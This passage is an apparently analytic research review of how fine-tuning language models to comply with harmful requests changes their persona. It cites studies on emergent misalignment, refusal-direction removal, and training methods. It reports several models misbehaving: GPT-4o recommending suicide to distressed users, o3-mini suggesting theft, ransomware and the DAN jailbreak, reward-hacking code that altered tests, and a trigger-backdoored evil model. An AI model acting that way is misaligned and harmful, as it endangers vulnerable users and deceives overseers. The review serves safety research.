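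Strong steering along one direction can shift an activation substantially along another, even when the cosine between them is small. Moving an activation 30 units along the compliant persona direction in Llama would also change its projection onto the refusal direction by 30 × −0.180 = −5.4 units. Whether this matters depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests normally lie along the refusal direction. Zhong and Li say the low cosine rules out direct cancellation of refusal, but partial cancellation is still possible.

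They did find that adding the refusal direction at an early layer failed to bring back Llama's refusals. If training had simply cancelled that direction, adding it back should have worked. Adding it at later layers restored up to 65.5 per cent. They caution that the early addition may have caused a separate failure. With that addition, one safety classifier flagged 98 per cent of Llama's answers as unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them.

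A low cosine also doesn't prove that two directions have different effects. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared were sometimes nearly perpendicular, yet steering along them changed refusal rates in much the same way. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier identified which of 30 personas was active in three chat models much better than cosine comparisons did. This result is about the similarity of activations, not directions, so it is only indirect evidence here.

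The cosines with the assistant axis give the refusal-only view more support. If becoming compliant meant leaving the assistant persona, the compliant direction should point away from the default assistant, giving a negative cosine. In both models the cosine is slightly positive, at around 0.1. Higher cosines are possible, since the main axis of variation across 88 traits had a cosine of about 0.52 with the assistant axis. The compliant direction in these models is therefore nearly perpendicular to the assistant axis. A large perpendicular move could still produce a different character without changing the projection onto the axis.

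### Whether a compliant persona is malicious

The instructions for the compliant persona don't describe malice. They call for accuracy, detail and respect for the reader, and most would be appropriate for a reference librarian. A direction built from harmless descriptions could still overlap with malice if models associate "unrestricted" experts with evil characters, as the jailbreak latent in Gemma 3 suggests they might.

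Zhong and Li had most of what they needed to check whether the compliant persona is also malicious. They extracted directions for eight other traits, including evil, callous and hostile, and found that steering towards antisocial traits made the models' answers more hostile. But they don't report the cosine similarity between the directions for the compliant persona and for evil, or hostility scores for models steered towards compliance. They checked answers to the 50 harmless questions only for refusals and coherence, and even a malicious assistant might correctly answer questions such as what the capital of France is or how a refrigerator works.

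## The case that the assistant persona weakens without a malicious one replacing it

A model can start behaving badly without adopting a malicious persona. On the weakened-assistant view, fine-tuning damages whatever keeps the model acting as a careful assistant. Its answers could then more often resemble the crime novels, forum jokes and rants in its pre-training data. Some would be harmful, but many would be merely odd, rude or confused.

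Wang and colleagues saw something like this after training GPT-4o on ordinary Python functions written by people. About 2 per cent of the model's answers counted as misaligned and 8 per cent as incoherent. When a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, the model suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. The training data contained no malice, and human-written data like this barely activated the toxic persona latent. Wang and colleagues doubt that this is emergent misalignment, partly because the answers are milder. Damage can therefore produce some bad answers, but it is less clear that it can produce the coherent malice that follows training on bad advice.

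### Assistant latents that fall after training on bad advice

In a follow-up to the search that found the toxic persona latent, OpenAI examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, numbered from #-1, which fell furthest. The researchers steered the misaligned models towards each latent to restore its activity, and for many of them this brought back good behaviour.

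Seven of the ten most effective features respond to text that answers or advises. Two of these respond to answers in question-and-answer text, and the other five to explanations, recommendations, planning, lifestyle advice and supportive tips. OpenAI links these seven to the assistant persona because post-training teaches a model to answer questions helpfully. The remaining three respond to sad news, formal documents and quotations in official announcements.

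The evidence is strongest for latent #-1:

- On web pages, it responds most to instructional articles, whose tone reminded the researchers of ChatGPT.
- In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens every assistant message, and no other latent is more active there.
- When GPT-4o answered the same questions as an assistant and as a user, only eight latents favoured the assistant's answers more.
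- Steering towards it produced clear, practical advice, while steering away produced abstract and whimsical answers.

Restoring latent #-1 reduced both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Every other latent that restored good behaviour made the answers less coherent.

Vetter and colleagues had similar success with open-weight models. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, restoring a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. In Gemma 2, restoring a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5 to 1.3 per cent. However, the models did not become more coherent, and those trained on bad security advice were harder to repair.

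Suppressing the assistant latents in an aligned model is a better test of whether their loss causes misalignment than strengthening them in a misaligned one. Strengthening them could correct the model's behavior even if their loss did not cause the problem, because a strong push towards calm, practical advice could outweigh a malicious persona that is still active.

### Why losing the assistant may not be enough

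OpenAI ran that test by steering the original GPT-4o away from the same latents. This should have misaligned the model if losing the assistant persona were enough to cause misalignment. But many of the latents that best repaired misaligned models had only a limited ability to misalign the original one. Latents for misaligned personas were effective at both. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour and that the assistant latents protect against it.

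A simple model with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Suppose a language model gives malicious answers only when its drive towards malice is greater than its protection:

| State of the model (invented numbers) | Drive | Protection | Malicious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | No |
| Original, assistant latent suppressed | 0 | 0 | No |
| Original, toxic persona added | 5 | 4 | Yes |
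| Trained on bad advice | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Trained on bad advice, assistant latent restored | 3 | 4 | No |

Restoring protection repairs the trained model, but removing protection from the original has no effect because the original has no malice to hold back. If compliance fine-tuning only lowered protection from 4 to 1, the model would still treat everyday users well, but it would be easier to corrupt because a drive of 2 would now be enough. Researchers could test for this by measuring how much steering towards the toxic persona it takes to misalign a model before and after compliance fine-tuning.

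The GPT-4o test is limited because OpenAI suppressed one latent at a time, whereas fine-tuning weakens many at once. The remaining latents may have sustained the assistant persona, so suppressing the whole group at once would be a stronger test. For now, the asymmetry and Nadaf's experiment, which prevented misalignment without intervening on the assistant axis, are both evidence that losing the assistant persona is not enough to cause misalignment, though the loss could still be necessary.

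### Erosion towards the base model

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, makes the stronger claim that losing the assistant persona explains the bad behaviour. Giordani argues that the harmful tendencies were already in the base model, that instruction training suppressed them, and that fine-tuning on insecure code lets them return. Giordani compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the instruct version, which had been trained as an assistant, and a copy of the instruct version fine-tuned on insecure code.

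One comparison measured the probability that each model gave to a prepared answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The probability was low for the instruct model and much higher for the base and insecure-code models, which gave similar values. After "I wish I could", the instruct model strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions over more words, including "control" and "erase".

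Giordani then looked for the same return to the base model in the activations. At each layer, the "alignment direction" was

*v* = (mean of *h* in the instruct model) − (mean of *h* in the base model)

with both averages taken over the opening 64 tokens of insecure-code answers. A model that kept what instruction training had added should project onto this direction much as the instruct model does. The insecure-code model did so in the early layers, but from around layer 30 its projection moved towards that of the base model. Giordani calls this erosion because the model seems to be losing a structure that instruction training built, with no sign of a new one.

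The method could not easily have detected a new malicious persona, because one could have formed perpendicular to this direction without changing the projection. The direction also includes everything else that instruction training changed, such as tone and format. Giordani found the same drift with directions computed from harmless text and takes this to mean that the erosion is general. It could equally mean that the direction has little to do with alignment specifically.

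The probabilities have a similar problem. These are average log probabilities for whole answers, where a figure closer to zero means that the model found the answer more probable:

| Prepared answers | Base | Instruct | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to factual questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
| Helpful answers to everyday requests | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Compliant answers to harmful requests | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |

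The instruct model assigned lower probabilities to all three kinds of answer than the base model did. Fine-tuning on insecure code reversed this, making the true and helpful answers more probable as well as the harmful ones, so the change was not specific to harm.

The erosion account also works only if the base model could plausibly give malicious answers. In the experiment by Kowal and colleagues, Qwen2-7B-Base scored only about 0.5 out of 100 for evil before any further training. A return to such a state seems unlikely to lead a model to argue for eradicating humanity. However, that model was smaller and was asked different questions. A fairer test would be to count how often Giordani's base and insecure-code models give malicious answers to the same everyday questions.

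The timing of misalignment gives the account some support. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models mastered their narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. Only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Misalignment would appear late if it were damage from too much training, but also if a malicious persona strengthened slowly.

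Drift in a model's internal representations may not reliably show that the assistant persona has weakened or that a malicious one has replaced it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models' representations moved back and forth throughout training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. Giordani compared models after training, so the comparison could not show whether their drift towards the base model tracked the misalignment as it developed or just happened to be present at the end.

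### Persona-model collapse

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to play any character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* calls this ability the persona model, and proposes that it deteriorates when a model becomes misaligned. If the assistant persona had only become malicious, the model could still convincingly play a nurse or a tour guide. After a collapse, it would play every character more crudely and less consistently. Both changes could happen in the same model.

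To test this, the researchers gave role-play questionnaires to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. They compared each original model with a copy trained on insecure code and a control copy trained on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. The researchers repeated each statement ten times per character, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

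Training on insecure code moved the ratings towards the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19 to 73 per cent. In the control it rose to 48 per cent, so training on any code could account for about half of the increase. The contrast was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where the share of extreme answers doubled from 30 to 60 per cent after insecure code but was 27 per cent after secure code.

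The characters' answers also became less stable. The researchers defined robustness as

robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated ratings)

so a fall of 75 per cent means four times as much variation. That was the average fall after insecure code, compared with 60 per cent after secure code. Most of the instability therefore came with the benign training too, although its form differed. When answers varied in the control models, they usually moved by a single point, whereas insecure-code models more often moved by two or more.

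These changes don't seem to reflect a general loss of ability. None of the four models scored detectably worse on a general knowledge test. GPT-4o also made no errors when it looked up a number in a table and replied in the same format as the questionnaire. But both Qwen models often gave incoherent answers to open-ended questions after fine-tuning. Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 51.2 when it was fine-tuned on insecure code and to 45.6 when it was fine-tuned on secure code, so its results are harder to attribute to misalignment.

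That matters because Qwen3 was also the model whose activations the researchers analysed. They recorded its activation for each of 1,000 character descriptions, then measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied. If *λ* is the variance along each main direction, the measure is

participation ratio = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100 / 52, or about 1.9, because one direction has most of the variance. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would not change the differences between them, so it could not explain a fall in the ratio.

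In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5 per cent after insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than in the control. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only half a percentage point. The researchers trained only one copy on each dataset, so a second run might give a different gap. A shift towards dark characters that affected some personas more than others could also lower the ratio.

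Another comparison tests the dark-character explanation more directly. The researchers had the original versions of three of the models play eight toxic characters, such as a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. These characters rated care and fairness low. The insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly, and most also gave higher ratings to values such as authority and purity. This pattern looks more like an assistant that has stopped distinguishing between values than like a villain. It could also come from a habit of choosing high numbers, or from a villain giving respectable answers.

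Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a similar mismatch after training Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified as aligned AI systems. A damaged assistant might claim to be aligned because it still identifies as the assistant, but a deceptive character would make the same claim.

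One finding fits the word "collapse" poorly. After training on insecure code, the average ratings of different characters moved further apart, by 70 per cent on the researchers' measure. If the model had simply lost its ability to tell characters apart, their answers should have converged. The researchers' explanation is that the characters became all-or-nothing versions of themselves, so they lost nuance more than distinctness.

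### Predictions for compliance data

OpenAI and Vetter et al. trained models on bad advice, Giordani analysed a model trained on insecure code, and the persona-collapse experiments used both kinds of data. None of them trained a model to answer harmful requests, so their accounts yield only predictions about the effects of that training.

Giordani came closest, using compliant answers to harmful requests as a probe. For these answers, the direction in which instruction training had most changed the final layer closely matched the second most important direction for insecure code. If one shared direction suppresses both harmful compliance and insecure code, weakening it by training on compliant answers should affect other behaviour too. For refusals of the same requests, the match had the opposite sign, which Giordani treats as further support. But the sign of each direction is arbitrary in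 this method, so refusals may share the direction just as much.

If the erosion account is right, a model trained to comply with harmful requests should become more like its base model, even on everyday questions. Its answers should become more varied and less polished, and they should be malicious about as often as the base model's. If the trained model often gave malicious answers when its base model almost never did, that would count against the account.

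OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one. If so, latent #-1 should fall if compliance training creates a new persona and hold steady if it only removes refusals. Researchers could measure it at the marker that opens the assistant's message, before the model has written anything harmful that might affect the reading. A fall in latent #-1 with no rise in the toxic persona latent would be the clearest sign that the assistant persona had weakened without a malicious one replacing it.

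The assistant persona may weaken only slightly. Lu and colleagues found that how-to questions and well-defined tasks keep models close to this persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature move them away. Many harmful requests are how-to questions, and a calm set of instructions resembles the text that activates latent #-1. However, the bad advice that suppressed this latent in GPT-4o also answered practical questions, so a familiar format does not guarantee that the persona stays strong.

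Persona-model collapse suggests that when a model produces misaligned content in the assistant's role, its concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and misaligned behaviour start to merge. Training it to answer harmful requests would encourage this directly, because the helpful answer is the harmful one. The model should then play characters more crudely and less consistently than a copy trained on harmless requests. Researchers could test this with questionnaires even on commercial models, since the questionnaires don't require access to a model's activations.

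Kabir and Tiganj trained models to comply with harmful requests, and those that learned by imitation lost capability and drifted most in their other behaviour. This drift is consistent with a damaged assistant persona, but a new persona could also cause it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring both the assistant and malicious personas in the same models.

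## Behaviour of models trained to answer every request

The three views make different predictions about a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests:

| Measurement | Bad character | Refusal only | Weakened assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to ordinary questions | Sometimes malicious, on many subjects | As good as before | More varied and careless, rarely malicious |
| Projection onto the evil vector | Rises | Stays the same | Changes little |
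| Assistant-persona latents | Probably fall | Stay the same | Fall |
| Recognition of harm | Survives | Survives | May fade |

The last row is the least useful for choosing between the views, because a malicious character and an obedient assistant could both know that a request is harmful. The most direct evidence on the first row comes from the helpful-only models that OpenAI uses for internal evaluations.

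### Helpful-only GPT-4o

According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI made its helpful-only GPT-4o in two stages. It first post-trained the model on data with safety-relevant questions and refusals filtered out. It then trained the model to answer every query, using a reward model (a second model that scores answers). The queries included requests for cruel insults and for instructions for self-harm and other dangerous or illegal activities.

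Before any further fine-tuning, this model gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time on the 44-question misalignment test. In about half of those answers, it responded to an innocent question about handling a personal problem by recommending suicide and giving detailed instructions. Most of the others were reckless instructions for dangerous activities or unrequested lists of insults. Wang and colleagues found no general misalignment across the test. They had not previously known about the suicide recommendations, and think the misalignment probably generalised from the helpful-only training.

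The model's average rate of recommending suicide is low, but its rate on a few questions could be very high. Four of the 44 questions come from vulnerable users, such as someone who thinks she is pregnant and whose partner has stopped replying. If all the suicide recommendations were answers to those four questions, the model would have recommended suicide in more than a third of its answers to them.

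The recommendations are hard to explain if the training removed only refusals, because these users asked for nothing that a model would need to refuse. But the filter may also have removed examples of how to answer people in distress well, since their messages could easily count as safety-relevant. The second stage then rewarded the model for giving self-harm instructions when users asked for them. Together, the filtering and the rewards could have taught the model to associate distress with self-harm instructions without making it hostile.

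The pattern of bad answers fits the weakened-assistant view. OpenAI had trained the model to comply with requests about insults, self-harm and dangerous activities, and these were also the subjects on which it misbehaved without being asked. A generally malicious character should also have given malicious answers about money, power or the future of humanity. Still, giving a lethal recommendation to someone who asked for help is worse than the carelessness that the weakened-assistant view predicts, and a bad character that appears only with vulnerable users would produce the same pattern.

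Helpful-only GPT-4o is also an imperfect example of compliance fine-tuning, because OpenAI changed the model's post-training from the start. Someone who removes the refusals from a published model begins with an assistant that has already learned how to treat people in distress.

### Further training on harmless data

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the helpful-only model on other data. Training on good synthetic data lowered its misalignment score or left it about the same. Some human-written data and examples of reward hacking raised the score to as much as three times its original level, to about 21 per cent.

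Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The examples here were coding answers that passed tests by altering them, skipping them or writing in the expected results. Training on similar data left the safety-trained GPT-4o at 0 per cent on the same evaluation. The human-written data included ordinary maths solutions and programming functions. Even the harmless sets could raise the helpful-only model's score.

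The additional bad answers were mostly of the kinds the model already gave. Maths solutions are unlikely to have taught it to recommend suicide, so the training probably strengthened an existing tendency or weakened whatever had been limiting it. Wang and colleagues suggest a link to earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. They don't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react the same way.

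In both helpful-only and safety-trained models, human-written data barely activated the toxic persona latent. Yet the helpful-only model gave misaligned answers while remaining coherent, unlike the safety-trained model. The safety-trained model may therefore have had some protection that was weaker or absent in the helpful-only model. If so, fine-tuning a helpful-only model on a company's own harmless documents could make the model's worst behaviour more common.

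### Helpful-only models trained on bad advice

After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, and in nearly the same pattern. In both, misalignment spread to many subjects beyond the few covered by the bad advice. If helpful-only training had already moved the model towards a malicious character, or weakened its protection against one, it should have been easier to misalign.

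This counts against a large difference in character between the two models, but a small one might not show, because the training sets may have been large enough to overwhelm any difference in protection against misalignment. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong health advice and found that mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the advice was wrong. Repeating this with both versions of GPT-4o would show whether the helpful-only model needs fewer bad examples to become misaligned.

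Reinforcement learning, by contrast, misaligned the helpful-only o3-mini more than the safety-trained version. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a model's initial behaviour matters more when the model learns from its own answers (on-policy training) than when it imitates answers written elsewhere (off-policy training).

Both versions of o3-mini scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test before this training, so if the hypothesis is right, the test did not detect the relevant difference in their behaviour. They may have differed in how often they refused. When a model refuses a test question, the researchers discard the refusal and sample another answer, so two models can have the same score even if one refuses much more often.

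One failed run may have exaggerated the gap between the safety-trained version of o3-mini and the version trained to answer every request. A training run that rewarded o3-mini for wrong health advice collapsed, and the model never earned a high reward or became misaligned. The paper appears to be referring to the safety-trained version. If so, the comparison on health advice is weak evidence of how easily each version becomes misaligned.

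The helpful-only o3-mini's initial score of 0 per cent is evidence of how a model behaves without refusal training. OpenAI post-trained it much like the ordinary version but left out all the safety data. When a user needed money quickly, the model mentioned OpenAI's guidelines in its written reasoning and suggested freelance work, selling unwanted belongings and tutoring. After training that rewarded insecure code, it answered the same question by suggesting theft, bank hacking and ransomware. In its reasoning, it first wrote that it couldn't suggest anything illegal, then cited a supposed exception in its policy and proposed portraying ChatGPT as the jailbreak character DAN.

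Leaving out safety data did not make o3-mini misaligned on this test, which is what the refusal-only view predicts. But the model still refused some prompts, so it had not learned to comply with everything. Helpful-only GPT-4o had been trained to answer every query, which may be why it scored 7 per cent instead of 0, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether that is the reason.

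In their 2025 work on insecure code, Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with a "jailbroken" control group of models that accepted harmful requests. The two groups behaved differently, which is evidence that accepting harmful requests and becoming broadly misaligned are different effects of fine-tuning. This does not show that the jailbroken models' character was unchanged, since they could differ from the insecure-code models and still be worse than the original model.

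### Claims to have a mind

Removing the refusal direction can change how a model describes itself. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed it from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from between 2 and 8 per cent to between 77 and 100 per cent.

The researchers then asked each model whether it was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it had a soul. They asked each question 100 times, and the models answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Removing the refusal direction raised the average answer to every question, by between 1.2 points (for being a person) and 2.9 points (for being an agent). It also made the models express much more belief in God.

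Kim and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from 260 harmful instructions, of which 89 per cent concerned malicious uses such as making weapons or attacking computers. Only six of the instructions scored above the minimum for implying that an AI has human qualities, so the result was not caused by deriving the direction from questions about machine minds.

A model may represent denying that it has a mind similarly to refusing a request. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared two directions inside Llama models, one from compliant answers to refusals and the other from denying that things have minds to affirming it. In the last layer of the base model, the directions were nearly perpendicular, at 97 degrees apart. In the chat model they were 122 degrees apart, so after post-training, affirming a mind pointed partly away from refusal. The angle did not shift significantly when the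 researchers used statements about physical properties instead, such as whether a robot is durable.

On the refusal-only view, the models' denials of having a mind could be a form of refusal that training removed along with the others. On the weakened-assistant view, the denials are part of how the assistant identifies itself, so losing them means that the assistant persona has changed. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations. The models also attributed more of a mind to cars, computers, mountains and the ocean, which suggests a general readiness to say that things have minds more than a new view of themselves. Ratings for humans rose much less, but they may have started near the top of the scale, with little room to rise.

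Kim and colleagues found no significant change in the models' ability to work out what people believe or intend, or in their scores on a general knowledge test. The higher ratings are therefore unlikely to come from broad damage to the models' abilities. The ratings are not evidence of malice either, because a model can claim to be conscious and still give good advice.

In one published example, the helpful-only o3-mini was asked what it really thought about women and men, and it replied that as an AI it had no personal beliefs or feelings. One answer is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model without refusal training can still describe itself as the usual assistant.

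A second study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), found that removing the refusal direction can also affect moral judgement. It measured how often models comply with borderline requests when their instructions assign them different personas. Removing the direction raised the compliance rate from 75 to 100 per cent in OLMo, 90 to 100 in Qwen and 70 to 95 in Llama. After the removal, the assigned persona made almost no difference to whether OLMo complied.

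Llama's moral judgement also got worse when the researchers removed the refusal direction, but not when they removed a persona direction. This is evidence that refusing and recognising harm are not fully separate in Llama, though training a model to comply might not have the same effect as removing the refusal direction.

### The missing toxic persona reading

These experiments leave the second and third rows of the table mostly empty. The most useful missing figure is how active the toxic persona latent is in helpful-only GPT-4o before further training. Wang and colleagues discuss the model's suicide recommendations in Appendix B, but the October 2025 version of their paper does not report this figure there or elsewhere.

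The paper reports the latent's activity in some fine-tuned helpful-only models, but only as an increase over the starting level, and the starting level is the figure needed here. A small increase would look the same whether the latent started at a normal level or was already unusually active in the helpful-only model. OpenAI's later study of the assistant latents does not include a measurement for a helpful-only model either.

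The closest later evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who extracted their evil vector from a public variant of gpt-oss-20b called AMORAL-GPT-OSS. They describe it as a model in which pressure to complete a task outweighs honesty, consent and authorisation. Its answers scored an average of 55.6 out of 100 for evil when it was instructed to be evil, and 3.8 when it was given the opposite instructions.

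So a model that puts compliance first can still behave well when told to. But neither figure shows how it behaves by default, and the high score could just mean that it obeys instructions to act evil. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the variant's ordinary projection with the original model's.

Su and colleagues measured evil projections, but in models they had deliberately trained to be evil. One version behaved evilly only when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, both its projection and its behaviour stayed close to normal, so measuring the projection only on everyday questions would miss this kind of evil persona.

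A useful test would compare the toxic persona latent's activity in helpful-only and safety-trained GPT-4o at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Researchers would need to report results for vulnerable users' questions separately. If the helpful-only model showed higher activity on just those questions, its suicide recommendations would look like a narrow result of the training. Higher activity on questions about money or history would suggest a broader change in character, though other differences in how OpenAI post-trained the two models could also explain it.

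## Whether the training method decides the outcome

OpenAI's helpful-only versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in too many ways to show how much the training method matters. Kabir and Tiganj made a cleaner comparison by starting from the same original models for each method. They used imitation, reinforcement learning or weight editing to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, then looked for other changes.

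### Three routes to the same compliance

All six altered models scored close to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, but they differed in how well they could still assess the requests. Each model rated how clearly a request broke safety policy, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. Reinforcement learning preserved these ratings, but imitation made them collapse. Weight editing weakened them somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

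Imitation also did the most damage to other abilities:

| Test (score out of 100) | Original | Reinforcement learning | Weight editing | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: school maths | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen: following instructions | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen: avoiding common falsehoods | 62.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 45.9 |
| Qwen: everyday moral judgement | 72.3 | 72.7 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
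| Llama: school maths | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama: following instructions | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama: avoiding common falsehoods | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama: everyday moral judgement | 70.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 52.2 |

The imitation-trained Llama could barely do school maths, and it scored zero on a programming test where the original scored 68.3. Its moral judgement score was close to chance. Because it failed at so many tasks, it is hard to claim that it specifically lost moral judgement or the ability to recognise harm. Kabir and Tiganj took its ratings of harmful requests from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer, so a badly formatted reply would not count against it. But this method doesn't help if the model can no longer understand the question. Qwen is a better case for a specific loss because it kept most of its maths ability, though it too became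 much worse at following instructions.

Reinforcement learning had a more selective effect on Llama. The model's maths and programming were intact, but it repeated more falsehoods, and its score for matching character traits to behaviour fell from 87.0 to 70.2. General damage doesn't explain this pattern well. The model's character may have changed, or rewarding harmful answers may only have taught it to favour the more offensive option whenever a test offers one. The same training changed Qwen's scores on these tests very little.

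Kabir and Tiganj also compared the models' activations with those of the originals, using two standard measures. Representational similarity analysis calculates the distance between the activations for every pair of prompts in each model, then checks how closely the two sets of distances match. Two models count as similar if, for example, both place a request for a phishing email close to a request for a computer virus and far from a request for a bread recipe. Centred kernel alignment makes a related comparison after subtracting each model's average activation. On both measures, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals, diverging mainly in the later layers, and the imitation-trained models moved furthest.

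A high similarity score does not rule out a change of character, because centred kernel alignment subtracts the average activation. If training moved the activations for every prompt the same distance towards "evil", the score would not show it. Measuring the fine-tuning shift along a persona vector would detect the change, but Kabir and Tiganj did not measure persona vectors.

Their closest measure of character was a set of questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Imitation changed the answers most in both families. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's Big Five answers stayed close to the original model's, but its dark-triad answers moved further. Llama's dark-triad answers also moved noticeably.

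The training that preserved most of what the models knew still changed their answers about the traits closest to malice. This gives the bad-character view only weak support. Most statements on the dark-triad questionnaire describe a dark trait, so a model that has learned to comply with whatever it is given could score higher just by agreeing more often. Kabir and Tiganj treat the questionnaires as descriptions of behaviour under standard prompts and do not claim that the models have personalities.

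### A reminder to think about safety

Kabir and Tiganj argue that the models trained by reinforcement learning still know what is harmful but no longer act on it, whereas imitation destroys the knowledge itself. To test this, they asked the models to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. A model that still recognises harm should respond to this reminder. These are the harmfulness scores without and with it:

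| Model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.0 → 1.0 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama | 5.0 → 2.7 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

The Qwen results fit the argument well, because the reminder almost completely restored safe behaviour after reinforcement learning and did little after imitation. The argument does not explain the Llama results, where the imitation-trained version improved by 2.4 points and the reinforcement-trained version by 2.3, and the imitation-trained version finished with the lower score. Kabir and Tiganj nevertheless describe imitation-trained models in general as unresponsive to the reminder.

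The imitation-trained Llama may have retained some knowledge of harm. Alternatively, the longer prompt may have confused a model that was already badly damaged, and a muddled answer would score lower for harm because it is less useful to a wrongdoer. Results on a second set of harmful requests give some support to the damage explanation. On these, the imitation-trained Llama complied only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent after reinforcement learning and 78 per cent after weight editing, and fewer of its answers were valid when it did comply. The three Llama models were therefore equally compliant only on the first set, which weakens any comparison that assumes they were matched.

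Kabir and Tiganj found a more consistent difference between the methods when they restored each model's activations along the original model's refusal direction. In both model families, this brought back refusals strongly in the weight-edited models, partly in those trained by reinforcement learning, and not in the imitation-trained ones. Restoring one signal was enough after weight editing because that was what the editing had removed, while imitation had changed too much else for a repair along a single direction to work.

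The models' self-reports were uninformative. The altered Qwen models mostly reported being no more willing than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. Most of the altered Llama models reported being more willing, but so did the original Llama, which normally refuses such requests.

Kabir and Tiganj had the computing power for only one training run of each kind, so chance could account for some of the differences. The settings also differed. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was a hundred times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj say they could not easily match the two methods, because the models complied less than after reinforcement learning if imitation stopped early, and deteriorated further if it continued. They accept that the settings may explain part of the extra damage.

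Imitation training does not always erase a model's recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues trained models on compliant answers the models had written themselves, and the models still recognized harm. The apparent difference between imitation and reinforcement learning may partly be due to how strong the training was.

### Training objectives and dark traits

A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on harmless data covering school maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and varied the length of training up to 800,000 tokens.

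To measure persona drift, they asked questions about the dark triad and recorded the probability that a model gave the answer typical of each trait. This is a questionnaire measure, like Kabir and Tiganj's, and does not examine activations. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B after long training on maths:

| Objective | What training does | Drift towards dark traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates the answers | Strongest |
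| Direct preference optimisation | Makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | Imitates, with some prompts requesting bad behaviour | Clear, close to supervised fine-tuning |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Imitates, with a label marking the kind of answer | Some |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation | Combines imitation with preferences | None detected |
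| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Imitates, with a penalty for departing from the original model | None detected |

The drift became pronounced only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. In shorter runs, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed fairly stable throughout, so the drift was not part of a general decline. It is still odd that training on correct maths answers moved a model towards narcissism or psychopathy. The answers show no sign of bad character, so the drift is hard to explain as the model's inference about who wrote them.

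The last objective in the table isolates the strength of training best. It minimises

loss on the training answers + λ × divergence from the original model's predictions

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty contains no lesson about safety or character. It only makes it costly for the model to change its predictions, and that was enough to prevent detectable drift.

The two preference methods are harder to interpret because their rejected answers included unsafe ones, so they also taught the model something about safety. But direct preference optimisation also used unsafe answers as rejected answers, and the model still drifted. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that imitating good answers anchors the model while the preferences separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

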